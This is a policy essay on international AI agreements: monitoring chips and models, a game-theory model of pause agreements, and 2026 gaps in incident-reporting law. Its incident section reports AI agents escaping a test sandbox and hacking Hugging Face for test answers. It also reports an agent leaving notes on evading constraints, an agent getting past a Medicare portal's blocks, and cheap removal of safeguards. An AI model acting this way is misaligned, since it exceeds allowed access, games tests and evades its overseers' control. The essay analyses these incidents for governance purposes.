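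Governments would raise Belfield's threshold over time so that only a few frontier systems needed scrutiny, whereas a limit that keeps a particular capability out of reach has to fall. Negotiators who write a single number into a treaty will have to decide which of these purposes it serves.

### Models that nobody can recall

Inspectors can watch a state destroy a chemical shell and be sure it is gone, but if a developer erased every copy of a trained model that inspectors knew about, nobody could prove that no others existed. A model is a file, and the largest open-weight models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable hard drive. During training, developers normally spread many copies across different machines and save snapshots. Barnett notes that the developer could secretly keep a copy more easily than any outsider could.

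A frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs to train but only a few to run, so once a dangerous model exists, inspectors would have to monitor small clusters as well as the largest data centres. They would have to keep monitoring even if the developer had honestly deleted everything.

Publishing a model's weights makes control even harder, and a developer may publish them soon after a capability first appears. DeepSeek claimed that its open-weight R1 rivalled the leading proprietary systems, and Ansari cites a finding that Chinese models have become competitive within months of leading American releases. If governments waited for a dangerous capability to appear before negotiating, a downloadable model with the same capability could well be circulating before their treaty took effect. The lag before open models match a new capability could grow if developers stopped publishing their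 best models, as they are free to do in most countries.

Gomes thinks restrictions on open weights could make matters worse, because people who cannot get a model legally may turn to smuggled chips, unapproved services or unsupervised providers. This argument is persuasive for today's models, which Barnett does not consider catastrophically dangerous either. It is less persuasive for a model that could substantially help someone make a biological weapon, because a single release would make the model available to everyone at once. Gomes supports safety tests before release. Those tests would have to measure what a model can do without its safeguards, since users can quickly remove them.

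### What a milder agreement would lose

Barnett argues that governments need largely the same monitoring to slow or steer AI development as to halt it. That is true if they want high confidence that rivals are complying, and the cost of monitoring affects whether rivals will agree to anything. But many plausible agreements would require less monitoring.

Export controls, or a deal that gave countries chips in return for accepting rules, would be much less effective if governments could not tell where chips had gone. A duty to report large training runs would weaken as algorithms improved, because developers could train capable models with less compute than the reporting threshold. Regulators could partly fix this by testing what models can do instead of counting FLOP. Legal liability and shared scientific assessments depend much less on compute, and Barnett accepts that comprehensive monitoring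 may matter little to a regime based on liability. But the release of a dangerous model would weaken almost any agreement, because governments could still warn one another but could not shut the model down.

Some doubt that compute was ever a good point of control. Mueller, cited by Ansari, describes AI compute as "just distributed computing" and thinks governing it would require total control of the world's distributed computing. Companies have already trained modest models across continents over ordinary internet connections, though it is unclear whether this method can keep up with the frontier. If Mueller is right, delay does less harm than Barnett thinks, because there was less control to lose. A late institution would then have to rely on tests, liability and rules on use, and governments could start work on those without waiting for better chips.

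### Steps that cost little now

Several of Barnett's recommendations would be useful under either a mild or a strict agreement. Governments could locate AI chips, fund monitoring research, and require developers to report dangerous capabilities and incidents. The United States and China could tell each other where their main AI data centres are. Scher and Thiergart also recommend starting early on data centres that rival governments could both trust, because auditors would need somewhere to rerun declared jobs.

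Location checks are probably the furthest along. A server sends a chip a message and times the reply. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a chip whose reply arrives within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Ansari cites an estimate that a worldwide network of these servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

The American chipmaker Nvidia already has software that works this way, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*. In November 2026 its use was still largely voluntary, and Nvidia did not automatically receive every customer's location data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. Nvidia has since said it will require non-American "neoclouds", companies that rent out AI chips, to install the software. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas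 now comes with new strict guidelines attached* puts the software's coverage at more than 100,000 GPUs. Epoch counts about 200 times as many frontier chips worldwide.

The Chip Security Act may extend this by requiring advanced AI chips sent abroad to have location tracking or another way to monitor where they are. It was not yet law in early December 2026, but congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* reports that chipmakers would also have to tell the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users. An industry group that includes Nvidia had earlier called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible.

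Barnett also proposes keeping chipmaking concentrated in a few places and steering small buyers towards renting computing power over the internet instead of owning chips. Both measures would make chips easier to track. They would burden countries that already have chips the least, and would leave poorer countries more dependent on foreign companies. Very strict export controls may also backfire. Ansari describes a game-theory model in which they push the rival state to develop its own technology faster.

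The American tracking system is meant to help enforce US export law, and Nvidia would use it to verify chips' locations when US officials inspect. China's cybersecurity agency has already questioned Nvidia about whether its products contain backdoors, so Beijing is unlikely to treat Nvidia's readings as neutral evidence. An international inspectorate could use the same technique, but it would need its own servers, and both Chinese and American engineers would have to examine its software. For monitoring tools that can also disable chips, Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve before anyone disables a chip.

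## How delay changes what rival states can agree

Two rivals can fail to agree on a limit even when inspectors could check it and both would benefit. Suppose the United States and China would each prefer a joint pause in AI development to a race. If China pauses, the United States does better still by carrying on and gaining a lead. If China carries on, the United States would be unwise to stop alone. Chinese officials can reason the same way, so both countries race. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft treaty on which Barnett's list is based, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in only about six months.

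Monitoring can change this if each country expects to catch the other in time to respond. Plan A, the scenario in *AI 2040* by the non-profit research group AI Futures Project, relies on this expectation. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. The group presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a forecast. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay by a contributor to the scenario, argues that China might accept because it is behind and an enforced tie would suit it.

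### Leader and follower

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, asks whether a pause like this could hold. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a leader and a follower that is six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, which means picking up methods the leader has already developed. Its progress is

$$\frac{dF_B}{dt} = a_B\,e^{\gamma_B t}\,\frac{\phi(F_B)}{\phi(0)} + \delta\,(F - F_B)$$

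Here $F$ is the leader's capability, $F_B$ is the follower's, and the left side is how fast the follower improves. The first term on the right is the follower's own research. It begins at speed $a_B$ and grows at rate $\gamma_B$ as the follower adds computing power. The $\phi$ ratio makes research faster as capability rises, because better AI helps with AI research. The second term is diffusion, through which the follower closes a fraction $\delta$ of the gap each month. It drops to zero if the follower takes the lead.

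Gan sets $\delta$ at 10.6% and assumes compute doubles every six months. Research capacity grows only with the square root of compute, so it doubles once a year. At the start, diffusion accounts for 81% of the follower's progress.

If the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to copy as it catches up, so it has to close the last part of the gap mostly through its own research and needs 12 months to close a six-month lead. In a simpler version with a constant research speed, the catch-up time divided by the lead is $(1+u)\ln(1+u)/u$, where $u$ is diffusion divided by the follower's own research when the leader stops. Catching up takes twice as long as the lead when $u$ is about four.

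If both countries pause, the gap between them stays the same, but both keep building data centres. A follower that secretly starts again after a year has twice the research capacity it had at the beginning, and catches up in 8.61 months. If it starts again after two years, it needs only 5.74 months.

The response window is this catch-up time minus the time the leader takes to restart, which is zero in Gan's main example. A monitoring system that took ten months to find a breach would be fast enough at the start of the pause, but a year into the pause, the follower would overtake the leader before the system found the breach.

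### What monitoring is worth

Gan gives each country the same payoffs, before the cost of monitoring:

| | Rival pauses | Rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| Country pauses | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Country advances | 3.2 | 1.0 |

Each country does better by advancing, whether its rival advances or pauses, yet each gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and only 1.0 if both race. With monitoring, the rival may discover a secret advance in time to restart its own work, and the country that cheated then gets 1.0 instead of 3.2.

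Let $m$ be the rate at which monitoring would detect a breach, in findings per month, and $w$ the response window in months. The chance of detecting a breach in time is $1 - e^{-mw}$. Cheating stops being worthwhile once $mw$ reaches $\ln[(3.2-1.0)/(2.5-1.0)]$, or 0.383. With a 12-month window, this threshold corresponds to 0.032 findings per month and a 32% chance of detection.

A pause is worth 1.5 more to each country than a race. Gan assumes monitoring costs 27 for each unit of $m$, so neither country will pay for more than 1.5/27, or 0.056, findings per month. The monitoring needed rises as the window shrinks and reaches this maximum at a critical window of 6.89 months.

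| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Monitoring needed (findings per month) | Payoff after monitoring costs | Would both accept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 | No, racing pays 1.0 |

After month 18.9, when the window passes 6.89 months, monitoring could still deter a breach but would cost more than the agreement is worth. Even before then, both countries could race, because each will race if it expects the other to.

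A 32% chance of detection deters cheating by making it a poor bet, but a government that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Limiting that chance of success to 10% would take 0.19 findings per month at the start, more than three times what either country would accept. Governments that focus on worst cases might therefore refuse an agreement that should work in theory.

### What would make an agreement last longer

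| Change to the main example | Last month at which both would accept |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same amount of safety research, and inspectors verify it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader and does not rely on diffusion | Never |

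Matched safety research helps because it makes the pause itself safer. In Gan's illustration, it cuts the risk of catastrophe under cooperation from 10% to 6.8%. The pause is then worth more to both countries, so they are less tempted to cheat and more willing to pay for monitoring.

Rivals with similar resources have a harder time reaching an agreement. If the follower had as much compute as the leader but was six months behind, it would be only 4.4 months from catching up when the pause began. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example, which is more than either country would pay for. If monitoring cost half as much, the critical window would fall to 3.45 months and the two could reach an agreement.

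If the countries are level in capability too, any secret progress immediately puts the cheating country ahead. An agreement is then possible only if a small lead is harmless. In the main example's terms, a lead shorter than 6.89 months must not be decisive.

### How far to trust the months

The calibration is illustrative, as Gan says. The six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time come from the AI Futures Project, as do the assumptions that AI would take 18 months to go from automating coding to surpassing top experts and that doing so at full speed would carry a 75% chance of catastrophe. The project's *How to pace the US frontier* gives the 18-month and 75% figures "for the sake of example". Gan also says that there is no evidence to guide the values the model assigns to survival and strategic control.

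The result depends a good deal on how fast compute grows. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* puts growth in OpenAI's stock of compute at about 2.2 times a year, compared with four times in Gan's model. At the slower rate, research capacity would take about 33 months to grow as much as it does in 18.9 months in Gan's model. But Epoch measures the stock in dollars, and a dollar buys more computing power each year, so the true difference is probably smaller.

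How long an agreement lasts also depends on which chips a cheat can use. Gan's follower restarts its whole research programme in secret. In Plan A, inspectors would find about 98.5% of existing chips and move them to monitored sites, leaving a secret project only the other 1.5%. *Introducing Plan A* reports an estimate that such a project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. If inspectors could find and monitor that many chips, an agreement might last much longer than Gan's figures suggest. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, doubts it, because each side would still have to trust the other's initial declarations, the monitoring hardware and the inspectors.

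Gan also assumes that overtaking the paused leader is decisive in itself. In the model, a follower that cheats from the first day pulls ahead, but the leader still reaches the top-expert level first if it restarts after the full 36-month pause. The shrinking window matters as much as Gan says only if a temporary lead is useful for something, such as a military advantage.

With those reservations, 18.9 months is far short of the five years Plan A needs. Cheaper monitoring helps, but not enough. Gan's figure of 31.8 months, which assumes monitoring at half the cost, is the point in a 36-month pause when too little time is left for a breach to succeed. For a longer pause, the same equation puts the limit at about month 37, less than two-thirds of the way through Plan A's five-year pause.

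### If governments start late

Gan models how long an agreement lasts once a pause has begun but does not examine what happens if governments start one late, so what follows is an inference from the model.

Delay alone does modest damage if the rivals' relative positions stay the same, because the leader also advances while the follower's compute grows. In Gan's full-speed race, the follower's catch-up time never falls below 9.9 months. In the main example, the window shrinks to that length about seven months into the pause, so an agreement that began with a 9.9-month window might last about 12 months instead of 19.

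Delay does much more damage if the follower builds up its own research in the meantime. In the main example, the follower's own research runs at 13% of the leader's speed at the same capability. Gan tries higher figures while keeping the lag at six months. At 27% the agreement lasts until month 8, at 42% until month 2.5, and at 71% the countries cannot reach one at all. China's investment in chipmaking could raise its figure. But if the United States pulled further ahead while governments waited, the window for agreement would probably lengthen.

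A delay could also be useful if engineers spent it making monitoring cheaper. They could also do much of that work during a pause, but a pause that is too expensive to monitor may never begin. Early spending on monitoring is therefore easier to justify than delay for its own sake.

### Bargaining before anyone has won

Delay can also change how the United States and China would divide the gains from superintelligence. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that the two countries might agree now that whoever reaches it first will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Most governments would prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of having all of it, but once one country has won the race, it has no reason to share.

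A simple calculation shows how the room for a deal shrinks as one country becomes more likely to win everything. Suppose each country values a share at its square root, so that a quarter of everything is worth half as much as the whole. At even odds, each would accept any guaranteed share above 25%, which leaves half of everything to bargain over. If one country has an 80% chance of winning, it would want at least 64% and its rival at least 4%, which leaves 32%. At 95 to 5, only 9.5% is left.

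Gan's model leaves this out because it assumes governments are risk-neutral. It still gives a similar result, because a follower that expects less from cooperation has more reason to gamble on a secret advance. If the leader expects 55% of the control after a race instead of half, the last month at which both would accept falls from 18.9 to 10.8. At 60%, it falls to 2.9.

But uncertainty also lets both sides expect to win. If each country in the square-root example believed it had a 75% chance, each would demand a share of at least 56%, and no division could satisfy both. No deal is possible once both put their chances above about 71%. Better information might then make a deal possible by showing one of them that it is losing. *Introducing Plan A* predicts that China will accept a tie for roughly this reason. It is less obvious why the United States would offer one. Scher and colleagues list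 giving up the American lead among the drawbacks of their own proposal.

An early promise to share must also hold once one side no longer needs the other. MacAskill and Moorhouse say only that a binding agreement is possible in principle. If the promise can't be enforced, the weaker country may place little value on it and keep racing.

### Early rules that last

Rules made early can outlast the conditions that produced them. MacAskill and Moorhouse point to space law, where the last significant international agreement has stood effectively unchanged for nearly 60 years. They expect major new agreements on outer space by around 2027, and think these could still apply when AI makes it practical to mine asteroids or build industry off Earth.

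The first country to make exclusive claims could turn a brief technological lead into a permanent one. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this with Russia, which used better military technology to expand its territory about 50-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900, and has remained powerful partly because of that land. A clear rule against exclusive claims would give other countries grounds to intervene while they were still strong enough to. MacAskill and Moorhouse similarly argue that the norms countries settle now on autonomous weapons could affect how many drones they build later.

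Space law is an easy test of this idea, because for most of those 60 years no country could make much money by breaking the rules. Arms control agreements, which constrain things governments badly want, have had shorter lives. *Introducing Plan A* notes that START and New START together lasted a few decades, until New START expired in 2026, and that the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. The essay concludes that the United States and China should plan to get what they need from a pause within a decade or two.

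### When the danger is easier to see

Agreement may also become easier later, because leaders who see the danger may accept terms they would refuse today. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that political will could change dramatically as AI starts to transform the world, and that governments have often made efforts on the necessary scale when they wanted to. In Plan A, the American government approaches China only after several alarming advances in AI.

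Gan's model partly supports this. Each country gains 1.5 from a pause, 0.9 of it from a lower risk of catastrophe, so governments that see more danger should be willing to pay for more monitoring. When Gan sets the chance of catastrophe at full speed to 25%, a pause is worth so little that the agreement lasts only until month 0.1.

At 75%, a race is so dangerous that the leader would rather let the follower get ahead than restart, and the follower knows it. The leader's threat to restart, which holds the agreement together, is not credible until safety research has made a race less deadly, which takes 6.1 months. Monitoring becomes too expensive again at month 10.4. Fear of a race therefore makes a pause more attractive, but can also make it harder to enforce if the fear is great enough.

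Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for their treaty does not exist today, but they want the terms ready for when it does. The American think tank IFP recommends a less demanding way to keep the option open. The US government would use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures before either government has decided whether it wants a pause.

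## Gaps left by national rules and missing incident duties in 2026

Most of the harms from delay described so far lie in the future, but some smaller ones occurred in the summer of 2026, when AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, strayed beyond their developers' tests and broke into other people's computers. Few laws required the developers to tell anyone. As of July 2025, only China and the European Union had adopted incident reporting mandates for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). Fischer and Presta (2026) note in *AI Goes Off Script* that no US federal law clearly requires a company to report such a breakout.

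### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit software flaws. It had turned off the safeguards that normally block hacking and confined the agents to a sandbox without internet access. The agents found a previously unknown flaw and used it to get online. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, to get the answers to the test (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*).

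The escape began around 9 July, according to Reuters reporting carried in Republic World's *OpenAI Misses Week‑Long Breach as Rogue AI Agent Hacks Company Systems*. *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026) takes the later dates from OpenAI's technical report. Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, gained administrator rights on at least one server and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, told Hugging Face the next day and went public on 21 July. By then Hugging Face had contained the attack and announced on 16 July that an autonomous agent was behind it.

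A duty to notify the victim would have made little difference, because OpenAI told Hugging Face about a day after it noticed the escape. The problem was that OpenAI took about ten days to notice. A rule on how companies contain and monitor tests of dangerous abilities might have changed the outcome if it had been in force by 9 July. Both companies are American, so a federal or even a state law could have covered them.

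A duty to report near misses might also have helped. Reuters' sources said that an agent had earlier left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how to escape OpenAI's constraints. Reuters could not link the notes to the attack, and OpenAI said the reporting contained several inaccuracies but did not specify them. Still, a regulator told about the notes before the attack could have asked how secure the sandbox was.

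California already had a reporting law, SB 53, but Arnold and Llerena doubt that it covered the attack. It applies to four kinds of "critical safety incident", three of which require actual harm. The fourth requires that a model use deception against its developer to escape control, that it do so outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, and that the episode demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". The last condition is the hardest to meet, since the attack injured nobody and did limited financial damage. A company therefore has to decide how dangerous an incident was before it knows whether to report it, although officials want the report to find that out.

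European law is broader. Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). OpenAI did report the attack to the office, but lawyers disagree about whether it had to. Fischer and Presta think the Act's definition arguably excludes the attack, because it caused no death, injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights or serious harm to property. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers it reportable but warns that future incidents may not be. The European Commission's guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but it is not binding.

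Publicity partly made up for the lack of an institution. The attack apparently prompted Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to review more than 140,000 of its own test runs. It found three cases in which Claude had got into other organisations' systems, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. Google's Gemini model hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, but Google told the public nearly two months later, when the *Wall Street Journal* asked for a comment. A confidential register of incidents could have warned every developer without any of them having to publish. An American register would have been enough for these three companies, but warning Chinese developers, who also run agents, would have required an international one.

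### The Medicare portal

In the second case, OpenAI gave an internal agent a question about public spending on medicines as part of a test. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health institute. It then got past the blocks on a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the Medicare health insurance scheme, and read non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

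The dates in the table come from emails and text messages presented to Australia's parliament. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets out those messages hour by hour.

| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event | Days since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in the United States) | The agent enters the portal | – |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
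| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 29 |
| 11 September | Agency staff see the email | 1 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the flaw and take the portal offline | 4 |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach | 4 |

The usual figure for OpenAI's delay is 84 days, as in Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. That figure runs from the American date of the breach to the Australian date of the email, but the actual gap is just under 83 days.

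If OpenAI had been required to notify Australia within 72 hours of 12 August, it would have done so at least 26 days earlier. California's longer 15-day limit would have brought the notice forward by two weeks, provided the law covered this kind of incident. OpenAI said it had spent the time "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later told a parliamentary inquiry that it would have been better to tell people while OpenAI had only partial information. He also agreed that the agency might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email, as Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports.

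No reporting deadline that starts at discovery would have shortened the first 54 days. Such a deadline could even lengthen that period, since a company that doesn't look for incidents has none to report. OpenAI found this breach only because it reviewed billions of past agent runs. Arnold and Llerena describe the same problem with risk assessments, which companies have a reason to skip or rush if the law attaches reporting duties to them but sets no minimum standard. The law would therefore have to require companies to search for incidents as well as report them.

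Companies will also disclose less if officials can use their reports against them. Australia has considered whether the breach was a crime. The European Commission states that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but Australia's plan for a reporting law, announced on 10 November, does not yet address how officials may use what companies tell them, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026).

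An Australian law in force by 12 August could have dealt with the notification problem, because it would have applied to OpenAI as a condition of operating in the country. But the government would also have had to be ready for the warning. OpenAI wrote to a public tip inbox that staff checked once a day, and the government then took more than a week to tell its own AI Safety Institute. Australia could have set up a 24-hour contact point without asking any other country.

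The scale of these incidents makes reporting them an international problem. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents in which its agents did things their users had not intended. A shared directory of national contact points would save companies from guessing whom to contact in each country. Governments could also agree to pass warnings to one another, so that if American officials heard of a breach in Australia, the Australian government would not have to wait for the company to report it. The United States and China have agreed on an incident channel between themselves, but it would not have helped Australia. The directory and the warning agreement would have had to exist by August 2026, and they need little more than a list of names and a common form.

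Even so, a legal deadline does not guarantee prompt reporting. Services Australia must report certain breaches of personal data to the national privacy regulator. Between mid-2018 and mid-2025 it reported 165, 117 of them 50 or more days after learning of the breach, according to an audit described in iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*.

### Eighteen days without a model

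In June 2026 a US directive on foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's models led to an 18-day shutdown for all users. Rules based on nationality are hard to apply to an online service, because a company may know a customer's address and payment card without knowing their citizenship. Closing the service to everyone can be the quickest way to be sure of complying.

The problem was the lack of an agreed access rule, not a failure to report. Such a rule would settle how much notice a government gives before it cuts off foreign users and which of them keep access in the meantime. If the hospital in Ghana had built its discharge letters on one of these models instead of DeepSeek's, it would have lost the service for 18 days, whatever Ghanaian law required and however carefully the hospital had used it.

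The US government could have spared its own citizens by giving the company time to check its users. No foreign law could have kept the service open abroad, which would have required a promise of continued access from the US government before June 2026. Such a promise would have been hard to get, since governments usually reserve the right to act on national security. A notice period, with exemptions for hospitals and government testers, seems more realistic.

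The exemption for testers matters because regulators cannot assess a model they cannot use. After US export control orders, it took the EU months to get access to Anthropic's Mythos model for testing, and an EU official admitted that this could happen again, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*. The United States could restrict a model's use abroad at short notice, but it had no clear federal rule requiring a company to report that its model had hacked someone.

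### When national rules take effect

| Jurisdiction | Rule | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| China | Incident reporting for general-purpose AI | Adopted by July 2025 |
| European Union | Duties on general-purpose models, including incident reports | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| European Union | Duties on high-risk uses of AI | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| California | SB 53: reports within 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | In force |
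| New York | RAISE Act: reports within 72 hours | January 2027 |
| Illinois | SB 315: reports within 72 hours; audits | Reports from early 2027, audits from 2028 |
| United States (federal) | Voluntary federal process and White House accord | Accord signed 29 September 2026 |
| Australia | Security controls, independent evaluation and rapid incident reports | Announced 10 November 2026; no draft law or start date |
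| United Kingdom | No frontier AI law | No bill as of September 2026 |

National law can be slow as well. The EU agreed its AI Act in 2024, and the last of its high-risk duties will apply four years later. Treaties in the earlier sample took less time, an average of 2.9 years from agreement to entry into force.

New York and Illinois set shorter reporting deadlines than California but share its narrow definition of an incident. Fischer and Presta conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met that definition. If a similar attack happens in February 2027, the developer may still not have to report it, even though three states will have reporting laws.

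OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, promising four layers of controls and audits. The accord is voluntary, so a company can drop out without breaking any law. But if the signatories keep their word, all six could undergo outside audits before Illinois starts requiring them in 2028.

Victims may have trouble using the courts to make up for weak rules. The main US computer crime law requires proof that someone intentionally gained unauthorised access, which is hard to show when an AI agent acted on its own. The EU has shelved proposed rules that would have made it easier to hold AI providers liable.

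British politicians have taken some steps since September but have not introduced a bill. On 18 November, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, listed ten gaps in the country's AI safety framework, including the lack of mandatory incident reporting and of any power to halt a model's deployment. The committee also wants international cooperation and a convention on AI safety.

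### Why an international body needs national regulators

An international body would inherit most of these gaps, because treaties depend on national law to reach companies. If one started collecting incident reports in January 2027, the United Kingdom could forward only what companies had chosen to tell it. The UK AI Security Institute is not a regulator, and the Commons committee warns that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee disclosure of incidents or access to models before release. American states would have few reports to send because they define incidents narrowly. Some state laws also restrict what officials may share from companies' assessments of internally used models, according to Arnold and Llerena. These are often a company's most capable models.

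Inspection and enforcement also depend on national law. International inspectors could enter a data centre in California only if American law allowed it, and if they found a violation, somebody with legal authority over the company would have to act on it. The EU's AI Office has that authority over general-purpose models, but it has only about 125 staff, which Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, considers far too few. An international body could lend such an office experts, but it could not give the British institute a power that the UK Parliament has withheld.

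Governments can agree on some things before they finish building national regulators. Australia is still drafting its law and the United Kingdom has not begun, so both could easily adopt a common definition of an incident now. New York and Illinois show that definitions spread easily, even poor ones. Arnold and Llerena propose that companies report events that are unexpected, that reveal advanced abilities in areas such as hacking, or that expose a security failure, even when nobody has been harmed. They suggest a short notice first and a full report once the company has dealt with the emergency. Article 78(5) of the AI Act already permits the EU to share confidential information with countries that sign confidentiality agreements.

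### How much European law could do alone

Some of this may not need a new institution, since the EU already regulates foreign companies that want its customers. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier calls the AI Act "fully fit for purpose", as it makes companies assess and reduce risks under threat of large fines or bans. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, less than four weeks after its new powers began, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. If the answers are inadequate, it can evaluate a model itself. A developer that has built a reporting system for Europe might well find it easiest to use the same system everywhere.

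The Hugging Face attack is an early test of this reach. The AI Office judged that what OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered was insufficient, and is investigating both. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test, since it generally exempts research and testing before release. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said that the rules do not apply during testing but do apply once a model gets out and affects the EU market. If the courts agree, European law will cover some accidents in Californian laboratories. As of mid-October, the Commission had found no violation and imposed no penalty.

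European law would have done much less for Australia. The Act requires companies to report to European authorities, and the official's argument depends on an effect on the European market. Australia can write its own version, and OpenAI has said it would welcome mandatory reporting there. Other rich countries could also write their own. A small country with few paying customers has less leverage over a developer and may not have a regulator to receive the report. Such a country would benefit more from other governments' warnings than from its own law.

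The EU has the least power when the obstacle is another government. It can fine Anthropic, but it had to wait for access to Mythos like everyone else affected by the American orders. President Trump opposes regulating the industry, and earlier European investigations of technology companies angered Washington. A rule on access would have to restrict the US government itself, so it would need US consent.

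## The case for waiting, and designs that can be revised

The break-ins of 2026 show the harm that missing rules can allow, but bad rules do harm too, and an international institution can be as hard to reform as to create. The British historian of science David Collingridge described the underlying problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Society can easily change a technology while it is new, but cannot yet foresee the harm that would justify the change. Genus and Stirling quote his description of the later stage in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*: "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow."

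*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) points out that Collingridge did not think this dilemma was hopeless. He advised preferring decisions that are cheap to correct, and keeping fixed costs low when nobody knows what a correction would cost. He distrusted projects with long lead times, large units, heavy investment and specialised infrastructure, and his examples included tower blocks, nuclear power and the Space Shuttle. He was writing about technologies, but an AI inspectorate would have several of the same features. On the IAEA's timetable, it would take about nine years to open, and it would depend on monitoring equipment that engineers have not finished designing.

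History suggests that the dilemma is real but need not prevent effective regulation. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, notes that regulators made civil aviation and nuclear power very safe without fully understanding how rare disasters might happen. It helped that there were few nuclear plants, aircraft had standard designs, competent organisations ran both, and hardly anyone opposed strict safety. Frontier AI training also happens at few sites, but strict control has many opponents. The article puts AI in a harder group, with nanotechnology and synthetic biology, where one name covers so many activities that rules can easily miss the dangerous ones.

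### What early rules can get wrong

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act dates from 1984. Chesterman notes that, read literally, it made sharing a password with a spouse punishable by jail. It is also now too narrow to deal easily with break-ins by AI agents.

Rules based on training compute may have a similar flaw. Under the EU's guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification is significant, but removing a model's safeguards takes very little extra training. In an experiment that Gomes cites, this worked on an open-weight model and on one that OpenAI offered only through its own service, where it cost less than $0.20. A ban on publishing weights would not have prevented the second case.

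But waiting may not reveal a better target, since the dangerous feature can keep changing. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, see advantages in open-ended standards that leave regulators some discretion. A duty to maintain adequate safeguards, for example, could cover a cheap modification as well as a huge training run. National regulators and courts can work out what "adequate" means, but rival governments would probably argue about it, and inspectors cannot count adequacy the way they count chips. Open-ended standards are therefore better suited to duties to test and report than to limits that rivals have to verify.

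Another danger is an institution that exists mainly on paper. Chesterman writes that when the UN discussed AI at its Summit of the Future in 2024, there was "no appetite and even less money" for anything ambitious. Under those conditions, governments might create a body that reassures the public but does very little. Villalobos and Maas, in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, warn that a weak treaty could give the illusion of comprehensive regulation and crowd out better solutions. Some governments might also do only the minimum the treaty required.

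The alternative to a weak treaty is often no treaty. A weak one still brings governments together regularly, and those that want to do more can. The IAEA started with no inspectors and grew into a working inspectorate. It may be an exception, though, since one large study found that most treaties fail to produce their intended effects.

### Who would control an early institution

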